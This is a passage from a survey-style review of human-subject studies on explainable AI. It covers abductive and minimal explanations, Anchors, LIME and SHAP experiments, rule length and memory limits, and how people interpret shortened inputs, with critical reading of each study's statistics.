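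### Would people overread abductive explanations?

None of the four types was an abductive explanation. The counterfactual is the nearest in form, since it is also a short text naming a few features of a single instance. Its content is closer to that of a contrastive explanation, because it describes a change that would reverse the decision. An abductive explanation fixes the features it lists and lets the rest vary. The map does almost the opposite, varying only the two features it displays.

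The finding most likely to carry over to abductive explanations is that people assume the features they are shown are the most important ones. With the counterfactual, 61% failed to recognise that this didn't follow. An abductive explanation also shows only some of the features, so there is good reason to expect the same mistake. The bar chart result suggests that people may also assume they know which way a feature pushes the prediction, which an abductive explanation doesn't show either.

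The percentages don't apply directly to abductive explanations. None of the statements given to participants tested whether they would mistake sufficient conditions for required ones, which is probably the most tempting error with an abductive explanation. Xuan and colleagues also compared different types of explanation in different formats, rather than longer and shorter versions of the same type, so their results don't show whether cutting an explanation from four features to three would make people overread it more. An experiment could test this by showing people the cheap car's three-feature and four-feature explanations and asking about the price, the doors and the seats, with "cannot infer" among the possible answers.

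## Have explanations of this kind been tested on people?

Ignatiev, Izza, Bassan, Boumazouza and their colleagues report no experiment in which people used an abductive explanation backed by a proof, though someone else may have published one. The evidence about people comes from similar explanations, mainly those produced by Anchors, a program that uses sampling to search for short if-then rules.

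An abductive explanation is sufficient for the class, is minimal, and comes with a proof of both. How far results about a related kind of explanation apply to abductive explanations depends on which of these properties the two share.

### Few papers on explanations include a test on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a user evaluation, a human experiment or an end-user interview. The team read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

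The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues did not open the other 18,000 papers, so any paper that described its experiment in different words counted as having none. Their search terms left out "user study", the term the Anchors abstract uses for its experiment. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues counted. But even 607 papers would be only 3.3% of 18,254. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite put the share at one in five among 300 papers from leading AI conferences. The share depends on which papers one counts, but by all of these counts most papers have no test on people.

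Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants, and some studies only asked people whether they found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies had no baseline or placebo for comparison. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a survey of accepted papers, most of which proposed new methods and very few of which dealt with evaluation.

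Suh and colleagues also noticed that many of the papers that don't test their explanations on people justify this by treating the explanations as obviously clear because they are concise or use everyday language. Proponents of minimal explanations make the same assumption when they measure quality by the number of features.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the program returns a rule: if a text contains "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always call it positive. Anchors accepts a rule A when

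P(precision(A) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.95.

The first 0.95 is the precision that the rule should reach. The second is the confidence that it does reach it, which is necessary because the program only estimates precision from samples. The search works upwards from nothing:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend the rule by one condition that the instance meets, and do this for every such condition.
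3. Sample inputs that satisfy each extended rule and run the classifier on them to estimate the rule's precision. Spend most of the samples on rules that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten rules with the highest estimated precision.
5. If any of them passes the precision test, remember the one with the widest coverage, and from then on ignore rules that cover less.
6. Extend the remaining rules by another condition and repeat until there are none left.

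The samples are altered versions of the instance. For a text, the program replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same grammatical type. For a table, it keeps the conditions in the rule and takes the remaining values from a real row of data. An anchor is therefore sufficient only in a weaker sense than an abductive explanation, and Izza and colleagues found that it often fails to meet even its own target.

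The standard of minimality is also looser. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the program's forerunner, which looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough and used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort. The 2018 version selects for wide coverage instead, because a rule with wider coverage describes the classifier's behaviour on more inputs. This version only adds conditions and never checks whether an earlier one has become redundant.

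Anchors look much like abductive explanations and get longer in the same circumstances. For one man whose predicted chance of a high income was 57%, just above the boundary, the anchor had nine of a possible 12 conditions. One difference is that a condition in an anchor can be a range, such as a credit score of at most 649, whereas an abductive explanation fixes a feature at its exact value.

### The original test of Anchors

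Ribeiro and colleagues gave a forward simulation task with three programs to 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. The third program answered questions about a picture, and the students worked with two pictures.

For each of the two classifiers, a student first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted ten new ones. The student then saw two explanations, one at a time, and made ten more predictions after each. Each student used Anchors for one classifier and LIME for the other, with about half using each method on each classifier. For each picture, the students predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told them to make a prediction only if they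 were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The table gives the results after one explanation. The "right out of all" column multiplies the two columns before it, so it is approximate.

| Task | Explanation | Answered | Right when answering | Right out of all | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Income | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28.5 |
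| Income | Anchors | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 14.4 |
| First picture | none | 39.8% | 61.5% | 24% | 18.7 |
| First picture | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First picture | Anchors | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | none | 30.8% | 68.4% | 21% | 13.9 |
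| Second picture | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second picture | Anchors | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% | 3.7 |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the "right when answering" column. Students with an anchor were almost never wrong when they made a prediction, and they predicted faster. But they answered far fewer questions, and on every task the students with LIME gave more right answers in total. A second explanation narrowed the gap but did not close it. Students who had seen two explanations were right on about 54% of all income cases with Anchors and 71% with LIME. For rearrest, the figures were about 43% and 46%.

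Anchors helped people avoid mistakes. After two explanations of the rearrest classifier, students with Anchors made wrong predictions on about 2% of all cases, compared with 17% for students with LIME. This would benefit someone who can pass an uncertain case to a colleague, but someone who has to judge every case would have done better with LIME.

We would expect roughly this from rules with no "else" part, since most cases fall outside any one rule. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, an average anchor covered between 8% and 11% of people for three income classifiers, and between 1% and 7% for three rearrest classifiers. The students answered more often than that, so they may have seen unusually broad rules or also used what they had learned from the unexplained predictions. Choosing which explanations to show can also help. For one rearrest classifier, ten anchors picked to cover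 as many people as possible covered about half of them.

The students were cautious, whereas most people in the study by Xuan and colleagues failed to notice that an explanation left a question open. Several things may explain the difference. The students knew some machine learning, the instructions encouraged caution, and a rule's conditions for applying are explicit. The students also had an easier question to answer, which was whether a new case met those conditions. The task did not separately test whether they mistook sufficient conditions for required ones.

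The comparison with no explanation also has a weakness. All participants first made predictions without explanations, and no group kept practising without them, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Testing without "I don't know"

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every question. They ran 39 in-person tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified the income data, and another labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The study tested LIME, Anchors, two other explanation methods, and a combination of all four.

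In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. The new inputs had no explanations, because an explanation can reveal the classifier's output.

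The second test was a version of counterfactual simulation. Participants saw an input, the classifier's output and an altered copy of the input, and predicted the output for the copy. They made these predictions first without an explanation of the original output, and then with one. In both tests, Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so people could not score well by guessing the true class or by assuming the output never changed.

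The table shows average accuracy before explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine the two tests, and the last two combine the two kinds of data.

| Results | Before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data | 70.74% | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Film reviews | 62.67% | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 |
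| Forward simulation | 69.71% | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.13% | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a statistically significant gain. For Anchors on the same data, the interval runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 14, so the results neither confirm a benefit nor rule out a fairly large one. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the study also does not show that LIME helps more than Anchors. Only about four people tested each of the ten combinations of data and method.

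*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents the income results as forward simulation accuracies of 81.9% for LIME, 75.8% for Anchors and 70.7% without explanations. These numbers are the baseline plus the changes in the first row of the table, so they mix forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation alone, the average gain with Anchors was less than one point.

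Chen and colleagues also trained a program to do the participants' task. After 1,000 training examples, it predicted the income classifier's output with 93.7% accuracy with Anchors explanations, 100% with LIME and 88.7% with neither. But the program received the explanation of each test input, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld from people. The result shows that the explanations contain useful information about the inputs they explain, but not that a reader can apply it to new inputs.

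One of the film reviews shows why a sufficient condition may not help people predict the effect of a change. The classifier had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so participants could not use it to tell that the output had switched to negative. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers to this question were right after explanations. Even a rigorously proved abductive explanation would have left participants with the same problem.

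### Detecting machine-written text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) found no benefit from Anchors on a harder task. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a document as written by a person or by a machine. Each worked with one of three detectors and one explanation method, so each method had 12 participants. They predicted the labels of 18 documents, saw explanations for 18 similar ones, and then predicted the first 18 again.

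| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 |

People performed worse after seeing LIME explanations, yet they rated LIME the most useful of the three methods and Anchors the least. Performance dropped with all three detectors, although the drop was not statistically significant for any single detector.

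The Anchors result is weak evidence about formal explanations because the rules were much less reliable than usual. With its standard settings, Anchors often failed to explain a single document within an hour. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore lowered the precision target from 0.95 to 0.75 and limited the number of samples. Repeated runs on the same document often produced quite different rules, with agreement between runs of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A solver that checks the features in a fixed order gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same document.

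For a third of the document pairs, the researchers deliberately matched an explained document with a test document to which the same rule applied. This favored Anchors, but accuracy still rose by only half a point. The words that distinguish machine-written text may be too subtle for people to learn from a few examples, whatever the form of the explanation.

The study also cannot show whether short explanations are better. SHAP, which scored every word, did better than LIME, which showed only the ten most influential words. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may be part of the reason, but the two methods also calculate their scores differently, and LIME's were less faithful to the detectors in most of the automated checks.

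### Rules written by hand

A researcher can avoid unreliable explanations by inventing the classifier as well. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, made up a system that advises people with diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. It followed simple rules, such as a lower dose for anyone who plans to drink more than one unit of alcohol. Healthy volunteers imagined themselves as patients. A third saw rule-based explanations, a third saw examples of similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

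The rules named a single decisive factor, the value that led to the advice, and the value that would have changed it. They therefore resemble a one-feature abductive explanation combined with a contrastive one. The researchers did not use a program to minimise the rules or a solver to prove them, but they knew the system's thresholds because they had set them.

In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. They also picked the factor they thought would decide it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at picking the decisive factor than either of the other groups. They were not significantly better at predicting the advice, even though they felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did. Across all participants, there was no significant link between how well people thought they understood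 the system and how well they did on either measure.

Van der Waa and colleagues offer two reasons why the explanations didn't improve prediction. The advice may have been too intuitive, since even people without explanations picked the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Many participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Abductive explanations would probably have the second problem too, because they also explain one decision at a time.

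In the second experiment, 45 other people received advice that was wrong a third of the time. They learned this from feedback during practice, then decided on a dose in 30 situations. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The effect of rules on following the advice was only just significant (p = 0.049), after the researchers had excluded one person in the rule group who followed the advice unusually rarely. If the effect is real, a short and accurate reason can make advice more persuasive without helping people see when it is wrong.

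### Logical explanations outside machine learning

Neither the anchors nor the hand-written rules come with a proof. Research on ontologies does provide proofs, but for a different kind of system. An ontology is a collection of logical statements about a subject, such as that every pizza of a certain type has a certain topping. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. *In the Heart of the Beholder*, presented by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues at a 2026 workshop, reports several studies of how people understand a reasoner's results.

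One experiment dealt with conclusions that do not follow from an ontology. Suppose an ontology lists the ingredients of a pizza Margherita, all of them vegetarian, and defines vegetarian food as food with only vegetarian ingredients. It does not follow that a Margherita is vegetarian, because the ontology does not rule out other ingredients. A counterexample would describe a Margherita with an extra ingredient. Abduction would produce a statement to add to the ontology, namely that a Margherita has no other ingredients.

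For ontologies, "abduction" means finding what to add so that a missing conclusion follows, whereas an abductive explanation of a classifier selects from feature values already present. Both give conditions that are logically sufficient for a conclusion, and programs compute both using exact logic. But the ontology version explains why something does not follow, and it involves no classifier or instance.

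The team showed 63 computer science students an example of a statement that did not follow from an ontology, and assigned each student to see an explanation by abduction, an explanation by counterexample or no explanation. The students then judged whether similar statements followed from the ontology. Out of 24 possible points, they averaged 20.8 with abduction, 21.5 with counterexamples and 21.2 with no explanation, and the differences were not significant. The questions were too easy to reveal much, since students without explanations already got 88% of the points. The study also had far fewer participants than the 158 the team had planned for.

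Borgwardt and colleagues then interviewed 18 people who used a real ontology editor to repair ontologies with missing conclusions. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred the reverse. They were trying to make a conclusion follow, and abduction showed them how, so their preference for it may reflect the task more than any gain in understanding.

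Another experiment used proofs as explanations. In formal explanations of classifiers, the solver's proof normally stays hidden and the reader sees only the list of features. Here, 95 participants explored step-by-step proofs on a screen. Each studied one proof after watching a video about its subject and another without preparation. The researchers expected people to need less time and fewer clicks after the video, and to find the proof easier, but the results were not statistically significant. Everyone saw proofs, so the experiment could not measure whether seeing a proof helps a reader more than being told that it exists.

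## Does removing detail make an explanation easier to use?

Proponents of short explanations often rely on Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) cites Miller in warning that abductive explanations may be too large for human decision makers, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) gives a similar warning. Cooper and Amgoud use people's cognitive limits to justify minimality itself.

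*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) limits the size of its explanations based on an experiment. It reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found people were most accurate when an explanation contained at most eight concepts.

### Seven items of what?

Psychologists are less sure of the number seven than these papers suggest. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller raised it cautiously and asked whether it was only a coincidence that people can tell apart six or seven categories and recall about as many chunks, or meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes the psychologist Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four chunks.

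Memory capacity also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. In experiments summarised in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, however long the list was.

These figures don't give a limit on the number of features, because several features can form one chunk. Any such limit would also apply only when readers have to remember the explanation, and an applicant with a refusal letter can reread it. Memory matters more when people study explanations and then make predictions without them, as in Hase and Bansal's tests.

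### Reading rules about aliens

In the study by Lage and colleagues, people had the explanation in front of them, so the task tested reading more than memory. The team ran six experiments, three with rules about aliens' food and three with rules about their medicine, and recruited 150 people for each. It analysed answers from 367 of the 900 people and excluded the rest, mainly because they had made too many mistakes on the practice questions.

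For both food and medicine, the three experiments varied different things:

- the length of the rules, with two, five or ten lines, and two or five terms in each line's output
- the number of new concepts, which was one, three or five
- how often the input conditions recurred, from two to five times

A new concept is a term that the rules define. In an example from an earlier version of the study, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and another rule uses "windy" to decide what the alien should eat. The researchers either defined a term like this or wrote out its meaning wherever the rules needed it.

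All participants answered simulation questions, verification questions and questions about a changed input. The table shows the estimated change in answer time for correct answers only.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| one more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| one more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
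| one more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
| concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effects of new concepts were significant for both food and medicine, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The effects of length were significant only for medicine according to the published p-values, but only for food according to the paper's text.

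Naming a concept and defining it separately made people slower, which the researchers had not expected. Each line became simpler, but people had to find both the definition and the rule that used it, and they were faster with fewer, longer lines.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took as long as they needed. The practice questions also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. With a time limit, the explanations that took longer to use might have led to more errors.

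The kind of question made more difference than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a right answer were roughly 80% lower. Working out what would change a decision is therefore harder than applying the rules as they stand, even when the explanation is short.

The earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), tested only whether people could verify a proposed answer. The team recruited 600 people and analysed the results of 452. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study, so the time added per line is not fixed.

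Accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer, but the decline was significant only for medicine. New concepts slowed people down, but for medicine, accuracy was significantly higher with them. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully. In the later study, neither rule length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy.

An abductive explanation is a single list of conditions joined by "and", so adding a feature is more like lengthening a line than adding another rule. If each feature adds about as much reading time as an output term did, the cheap car's four-feature explanation would take around two seconds longer to read than its three-feature one. Someone who checks hundreds of decisions a day might value the shorter version, but an owner who reads one explanation would hardly notice the difference.

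### A model with two features or eight

Fewer features improved accuracy in a study where people could see how the whole model worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which output a number instead of a class.

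The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding. The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000.

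In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions of the model and 252 had no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The table shows average results for the ordinary apartments, from the version of the paper published in 2021.

| Version | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and the model's price | Error in estimating the sale price |
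|---|---|---|---|
| two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| no model | | | $331,000 |

Cutting the model from eight features to two halved people's error in predicting its output when they could see the coefficients, but helped much less when the coefficients were hidden. People who saw all eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none, perhaps because the sum was too long to do in their heads. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern.

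This better understanding did not lead to better decisions. People with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. In the first experiment, the four groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they estimated the sale price (p = 0.06). On average, all four groups would have made more accurate estimates for these apartments by accepting the model's price.

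The researchers also tested whether people would notice a serious mistake, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because every bathroom adds $350,000 regardless of the apartment's size. Even people who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, in both the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001).

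The number of features had no consistent effect on this test. It made no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.29), but it did in the second (p = 0.045) and in a third with 1,000 people (p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that there was no strong effect and used only the two-feature model in their fourth experiment.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients no longer did worse. In the fourth, 800 people saw the model's prediction first, and the disadvantage came back. It disappeared for people who got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, even a two-feature explanation can distract people from a case they should check more closely.

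The study is good evidence that a short description can make a model easier to predict, but that description was complete, so people could use the two coefficients to calculate the model's predicted price for any apartment. An abductive explanation covers only the inputs that match it. The two-feature model was also simpler, whereas a minimal explanation does not simplify the classifier.

### Learning from shortened explanations

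Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) ran the experiment closest to the formal removal of irrelevant conditions, reported in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They wrote classification rules in answer set programming, a language in which a solver computes what follows from a list of rules. In a simplified example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it lives in water or mud.

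The researchers shorten explanations in two ways. Removal drops a condition, and clustering merges several values into one, such as "water or mud". They allow a change only if it preserves the answers for every instance in a chosen set. Call the rules P, the facts about one instance F, the solver's answers AS and the shortening m. The condition is that

for every instance F in the set: m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

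Shortening the original answers must give the same result as solving the shortened rules. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, removal can drop that condition. An abductive explanation with the full guarantee would have to keep it, because a flower without spiky leaves would have no scent. Removal is therefore more like the formal methods that use background knowledge.

The participants learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six features. For each kind, they studied two examples that belonged to the class, with explanations. They then classified six new examples, three of which belonged to the class, without explanations. Unlike the people who read about aliens, they had to remember what they had learned, so the argument from working memory is more relevant to them.

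Random assignment produced very unequal groups: 19 people saw full explanations, 19 saw clustered ones, 15 saw ones with details removed, and 44 saw explanations shortened in both ways. The paper gives the total as 99, but the groups add up to 97.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| all four groups | differed, p = 0.049 | differed, p = 0.001 |
| clustering against full | higher, p = 0.009 | no significant difference |
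| removal against full | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| both against full | higher, p = 0.016 | faster, p = 0.018 |
| both against clustering | no significant difference | faster, p = 0.017 |

Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19), but they were more confident in their right answers (80 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (69).

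Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details reduces effort, but their evidence is indirect. People who saw explanations with details removed but no clustering were not significantly faster than those who saw full explanations. With only 15 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The better evidence is that people were faster with both removal and clustering than with clustering alone, since those two groups differed only in whether irrelevant details were removed. The researchers compared answer times using a test that allows for unequal spread between groups and for multiple comparisons.

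The result for accuracy is less secure. The overall p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-values for individual pairs of groups appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six possible pairs, so the simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0083 for each pair, and neither of the two gains in accuracy meets that standard. A larger study with equal groups could determine whether accuracy improves.

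Saribatur and colleagues offer two possible reasons why removing detail didn't improve accuracy. The full explanations may already have been simple enough, or participants may not have realised why some details were missing. The first reason fits the "cognitive window" described in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), the idea that a rule learned by a machine helps people only within limits. Those limits depend on how many possible rules people would have to search through to learn the rule themselves, and on how complex it is to apply.

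If such a window exists, cutting an explanation from 30 conditions to five might improve accuracy a lot, even though cutting one from five to four might not improve it at all. These experiments couldn't test this, because even the longest rules about aliens had only ten lines.

### Covering more cases with the same number of features

Clustering may also have improved accuracy because it added information. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it lives in water doesn't learn what happens to a flower that lives in mud, while "water or mud" covers both. Removing a feature that every flower shares adds no information about which flowers have a scent. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the gain to the way clusters organise the details, but their experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the added information.

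*Logic-Based Explainability* describes a formal counterpart to clustering called inflated explanations, which replace a feature's single value with a set of values that preserves the guarantee. Finding one has no higher computational complexity than finding an ordinary abductive explanation.

The cheap car's shortest explanation is a low price, four seats and high safety, which together keep the score at 0.25 or above. Allowing more than four seats would lower that minimum to 0.05, which is still high enough for the car to be acceptable. "Four seats" can therefore become "four or more seats". The explanation still has three features, but it now covers 96 possible cars instead of 48.

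The gains in accuracy with apartments and flowers came from explanations that people could apply to other cases. Two visible coefficients give a price for any apartment, and "water or mud" covers two habitats. Removing details mainly saved people time. A solver that only counts features would rate the two explanations of the cheap car as equally good, although the inflated one covers twice as many cars.

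## Can people make sense of a minimal set of words or pixels?

A car owner understands what the car's price, number of seats and safety rating mean, even one at a time, but a single pixel, or a word taken out of its sentence, may mean nothing to a person. A neural network can still make the same prediction from a few pixels or words, so a set that is sufficient for the network may not be sufficient for a reader. Several teams have measured this gap by cutting inputs down to the part that is enough for a network's prediction and showing people what is left.

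These extracts carry a much weaker guarantee than abductive explanations, which hold whatever values the other features take. To test an extract, a program usually masks the rest of the input, for example by painting the other pixels grey, and runs the network once. Call the filler values z. With the same symbols as before, a set X of features passes when

κ(x) = c for the one input x that has xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X and xᵢ = zᵢ for all others.

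*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes this baseline sufficiency from probabilistic sufficiency, which samples the other features, and robust sufficiency, which covers a whole region around the instance. With a baseline, the result can depend on the filler. Consider the bank that accepts anyone with an income or a guarantor, and an applicant who has only an income. If the filler is "no", the extract has to include the income. If the filler is "yes", the empty set is sufficient, because the bank would approve an applicant with "yes" for both features.

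The task in these studies also differs from forward simulation. In most of them, people see only the extract and guess the label. Their scores measure whether the extract is sufficient for a human reader, but not whether they could predict the network's output for a new input. The researchers mostly chose inputs the network had classified correctly, so people could do well without knowing anything about the network.

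### Questions cut down to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened texts by repeatedly deleting the word that seemed to matter least to the network's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortened texts averaged about two words.

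In one example, the network was given a paragraph about how the inventor Nikola Tesla spent an investment from John Jacob Astor. It correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. In another example, the network correctly judged that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts a sentence about a man and a woman dancing. It still answered "contradiction" when only "dancing" was left, although that word fits the sentence about the man and woman.

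Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly answered examples from each task and gave the full versions to one group of online workers and the shortened versions to another. They also asked people to choose between each shortened text and the same number of randomly selected words. The table shows the results before and after further training of the networks. For questions about a paragraph, accuracy measures overlap with the right answer.

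| Task | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, shortened | Shortened, after retraining | Preferred to random words | Preferred, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3% | 50.6% |
| Neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9% | 56.9% |
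| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 61.6% | 61.9% |

Before retraining, people found most of the shortened texts about as good as random words. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the networks' overconfidence, because training had not made them less certain when a text no longer made sense. In one example, a network answers a question about the Broncos using a paragraph on where two American football teams practised. The program first deletes "Broncos" from the question. A reader can then no longer tell which team the question is about, but the network's answer stays the same.

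The team then trained the networks further to be uncertain about shortened texts. This hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the shortened questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. One question that had been cut to "Did" was now cut to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can answer. The extra length probably accounts for some of the improvement in people's accuracy, but it does not explain why they also came to prefer most of the texts to random selections of equal length. The new texts would score worse on a measure that rewards only brevity, even though people did better with them.

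### Film reviews and court cases

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied the length of extracts. They built a program in which one part extracts a fixed share of a text and another classifies the text from that extract alone. The extract is not minimal in the formal sense, because the researchers set its length.

The researchers used 100 film reviews that the program had correctly labelled as positive or negative, and made extracts containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each. For comparison, they selected random passages of the same total length. They then asked 110 online workers to guess whether the full reviews were positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece one together from several extracts.

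At 10% length, people were right 61% of the time with the program's extracts and 63% of the time with random text. The program's extracts were more useful at greater lengths. The next table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how many of a class's reviews people found with how often they were right when they named that class.

| Share of text | Negative, program | Negative, random | Positive, program | Positive, random |
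|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The gains levelled off at around 40% of the text, whereas Shen and colleagues note that most earlier programs had extracted 10% to 30% from the same reviews. People should do better with more text, so the comparison with random passages is more informative. It suggests that the shortest extracts had lost whatever made the program's choice of words useful to a reader. It does not show that random text is better, because the team's significance test (p = 0.02) compares the average label people gave, not how often they were right. The results also come from only one collection of reviews and one program.

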